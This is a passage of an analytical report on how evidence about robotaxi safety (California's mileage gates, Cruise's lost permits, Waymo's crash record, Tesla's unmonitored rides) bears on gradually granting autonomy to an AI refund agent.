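Outsiders have had limited means of checking. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA but can ask it to withhold the descriptions as confidential. Koopman says no other company redacts as much as Tesla. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes the same problem with federal records of fatal crashes.

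### California's 50,000 miles

In April 2026 California adopted rules that work much like the gates for the refund agent. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe enough, and get new approval for certain listed changes.

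If a light vehicle completes 50,000 miles without a crash, the 95% upper limit on its crash rate is about one crash per 17,000 miles. The next table compares this rate with human crash rates in the cities where Waymo operates, using benchmarks from Waymo.

| Type of crash | Human rate | Chance that an average human has none in 50,000 miles | Clean miles needed to show a rate no higher than the human one |
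|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1 per 265,000 miles | 83% | 800,000 |
| Airbag deployment | 1 per 620,000 miles | 92% | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 1 per 4.8 million miles | 99% | 14 million |

A car with five times the human rate of injury crashes would have a 39% chance of completing 50,000 miles without one. Showing that a car's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers would take even more driving, which RAND estimates at 275 million miles.

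Nearly all of the confidence therefore has to come from the safety case. Suppose an assessor thinks a car is equally likely to be as safe as a human driver or five times as dangerous. After 50,000 miles without an injury crash, the probability that it is as safe as a human driver rises from 50% to 68%. An assessor who was already 90% confident before the test ends at 95%.

Engineers can build that confidence by deliberately testing dangerous situations. They could have found out on a closed track, probably in an afternoon, that Uber's software couldn't handle a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. The 50,000 miles are better for finding problems that nobody thought to put in the safety case, such as a car stopping in front of a fire station.

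The DMV can also demote a company without withdrawing its permit, by restricting the number of cars, where they drive, their speed or the weather they operate in. The retailer could similarly lower the refund agent's daily cap while it investigates a problem.

### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, passed California's earlier approval stages quickly. In August 2023 the state allowed it to offer paid driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. About a week later, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed.

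On 2 October a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as an impact from the side and steered the car towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually right after a crash. A test that ended at impact would not have revealed the error.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing danger to the public and misrepresentation by Cruise. The DMV said that Cruise's staff had shown officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the full video for officials, that a poor internet connection had probably interfered, and that staff hadn't mentioned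 the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the next month.

Better disclosure might have helped Cruise recover afterward, though it would not have prevented the injury. Engineers may be able to fix a software fault, but a regulator who doubts a company's reports has to doubt its whole record. For the same reason, the retailer's reviewers should be able to open the refund agent's raw log without going through the team that wants the agent promoted.

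### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo has driven by far the most driverless miles in the United States, with 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes on surface streets with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
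| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The counts cover all such crashes in which a moving Waymo car hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault. The human figures come from police reports of crashes in the same cities, on the kinds of road Waymo uses. Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile. It also raises the figure for injury crashes to account for the 32% that people don't report to the police.

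This is a much fairer comparison than Tesla's, and Waymo publishes the identifiers of its crash reports so that others can repeat it. The conclusion holds even without the correction for unreported crashes. Removing that correction would lower the human drivers' injury rate from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage from 82% to 74%.

The adjustment for location is harder for outsiders to check. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates in the two cities are similar. Waymo's rate is therefore 90% below the benchmark in San Francisco and 71% below it in Phoenix. Waymo says that no comparison between human and driverless data is perfect. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so beating it doesn't prove that Waymo drives better than a sober, careful person.

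David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative argued that nobody can yet tell whether robotaxis crash more or less often than people do on similar trips (Fortune, 2026). His argument is still reasonable for minor crashes, since robotaxi companies report scratches that most people never would, but it is much less convincing for injuries. Waymo would need to have missed or misclassified more than 800 crashes for its injury rate to match the human benchmark. Deaths remain too rare to compare, because human drivers would cause only about three over this distance.

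### School buses

Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished installing a software fix on 17 November 2025, and it filed a recall in December (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, 2026).

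The fix may not have worked. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new query because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix. The agency has not yet reached a finding.

Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, so the incidents it covered could not have affected the crash comparison. Waymo's cars could have an excellent injury record while repeatedly breaking a rule that protects children. Much of the evidence came from outside the company. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta reported six, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026).

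Coglianese (2026) reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that the defect could make a car slow down or stop for a bus and then pass it. A test that checked only whether the car braked for the bus would have passed the faulty software. To catch the defect, engineers would have had to keep the bus in place and watch what the car did after braking.

Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. But a citation requires someone to see the violation and report it, and schools close for much of the summer. A staged test would be more convincing. If engineers parked a bus in the cars' path 300 times, in varied traffic, and every car waited, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 1%.

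The scale of the recall also shows a risk that human drivers don't pose. A driver who misunderstands the rule endangers the children on one route, but Waymo's cars shared their software, so the same error could occur in thousands of vehicles. Likewise, if one agent handles all 10,000 refund requests, a single gap in its instructions could affect every similar claim until someone notices.

### Tesla removes its monitors

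Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car as a safety monitor. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) counted 14 crashes in the first months, or one per 57,000 miles. It estimated that human drivers crash once per 200,000 miles if unreported crashes are included, and once per 500,000 miles if only police-recorded crashes are. Electrek pointed out that the robotaxis crashed this often even with someone on board to prevent crashes. The true gap may be smaller, because robotaxi companies must report even the lightest contact. At Waymo, 41% of reported collisions with vehicles or objects changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour.

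Tesla began gradually removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. Outside trackers first saw signs in August that the whole Austin fleet was running without monitors, according to IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026). In September Tesla added the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, so a person on board could not take over in the usual way. NHTSA opened an audit of the Cybercab's safety certification on the day the service began, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

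In July Tesla said that its robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without a monitor and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Yet its reports to NHTSA show three driverless crashes in each month from May to July. The crashes may have been trivial, but "notable" has no fixed meaning, so a company can decide what counts as notable after seeing the crashes.

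*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a blog critical of Tesla, counts 24 driverless crashes in nearly 2 million miles up to the end of September. Fifteen of them came in August and September, which the blog treats as a deterioration, but the fleet was growing fast. Tesla announced its millionth driverless mile at the start of September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). If the mileage grew steadily between the two announcements, the cars had one crash per 57,000 miles up to the end of July and about one per 100,000 miles in August and September. There were too few crashes to prove that safety improved, but these rates don't show that it declined.

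Tesla has not removed people entirely. Motorhead found five crashes in which an employee was driving the car remotely, three since January. In most, the car had stopped or could not continue on its own. Tesla still marked its automated system as engaged in all five reports. A person's error can therefore appear in the crash reports as the software's, and the mileage attributed to the software may include difficult moments that a person handled. Motorhead found no crash with a remote driver in more than 2,700 reports by Waymo and its rival Zoox.

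Tesla published its first robotaxi safety report in October. According to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a short summary in Chinese, the report covers 3.1 million miles with no injuries, while human drivers would be expected to have nine injury crashes over that distance. If both numbers are right, a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of such a record. But Motorhead lists a driverless crash in August or September that put someone in hospital. Tesla's report and Motorhead's list may count different trips. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports eight Cybercab crashes in two months. Two of them caused injuries, and both happened in high-speed tests with a test driver.

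On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the total may include supervised miles. Most of the fleet of more than 1,300 cars operates in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions than other states. Tesla still has no permit for paid driverless rides in California, so most of its expansion has happened outside that state's permit process.

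### Which evidence predicted driverless performance?

Safety in early driverless miles has been the best predictor of safety in later ones. Waymo's researchers found that its driverless cars had about 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers after 7.1 million miles, though that result was based on three crashes. The reduction was 80% at 127 million miles, according to Fortune, and 82% at 271 million. Waymo added cities during this period, so the results also carried over to new places.

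Waymo is also the company that did best, so its record alone is a biased sample, like the returns of the best of many trading strategies. In September 2023, Cruise reported 65% fewer collisions over its first million driverless miles than human ride-hail drivers would have had. It lost its permits the following month. A million miles was enough to measure common collisions, but not to show how the software would respond to a person trapped under the car.

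Tesla's monitored rides predicted its driverless crash rate fairly well. The cars crashed once every 57,000 miles with monitors and about once every 83,000 without them. The counts are small, so the true rates could be equal. The monitors may have prevented few minor crashes, or the software may have improved enough to make up for their absence. The monitored rides also carried passengers in one of the cities where the driverless rides ran, so little changed when the monitors left. FSD's billions of miles in private cars were much less informative, because drivers chose when to use it and took over when it struggled.

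Nobody outside Tesla can say what its shadow data predicted, but Tesla's actions suggest that it didn't consider the data sufficient. Tesla announced shadow mode more than nine years before its first rides without a monitor, and in between it put a human monitor in the car.

### Where the comparison with software agents fails

Miles are a natural measure of a car's exposure to risk. One mile in Phoenix is roughly comparable to another, and the police have counted human drivers' crashes per mile for decades. The refund retailer has to create its own benchmark by paying reviewers to check its staff's decisions. It also can't rely on outsiders to notice the agent's mistakes, as someone did when they filmed the Waymo car in Atlanta, because a wrongly paid claim looks like any other payment.

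Other drivers mostly want to avoid a crash, which helps the car, but some of the refund agent's customers want it to fail. So Waymo's steady results over hundreds of millions of miles are weak evidence that an agent's error rate will stay steady.

A robotaxi company also controls its software and can test a new version for months before installing it, whereas the retailer's vendor may change the model with little notice, or without telling the retailer at all. And a fleet grows only as fast as the company can build and maintain cars, which gave regulators some time to react to Cruise, while changing one setting can take software from 100 refunds a day to 10,000.

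Some differences favour the retailer. It can rerun old requests easily, while a car company has to drive or simulate every mile. It can also undo some errors. For small refunds, the retailer can therefore move to live operation much sooner than a robotaxi company could, and learn from mistakes that would be unacceptable on the road.
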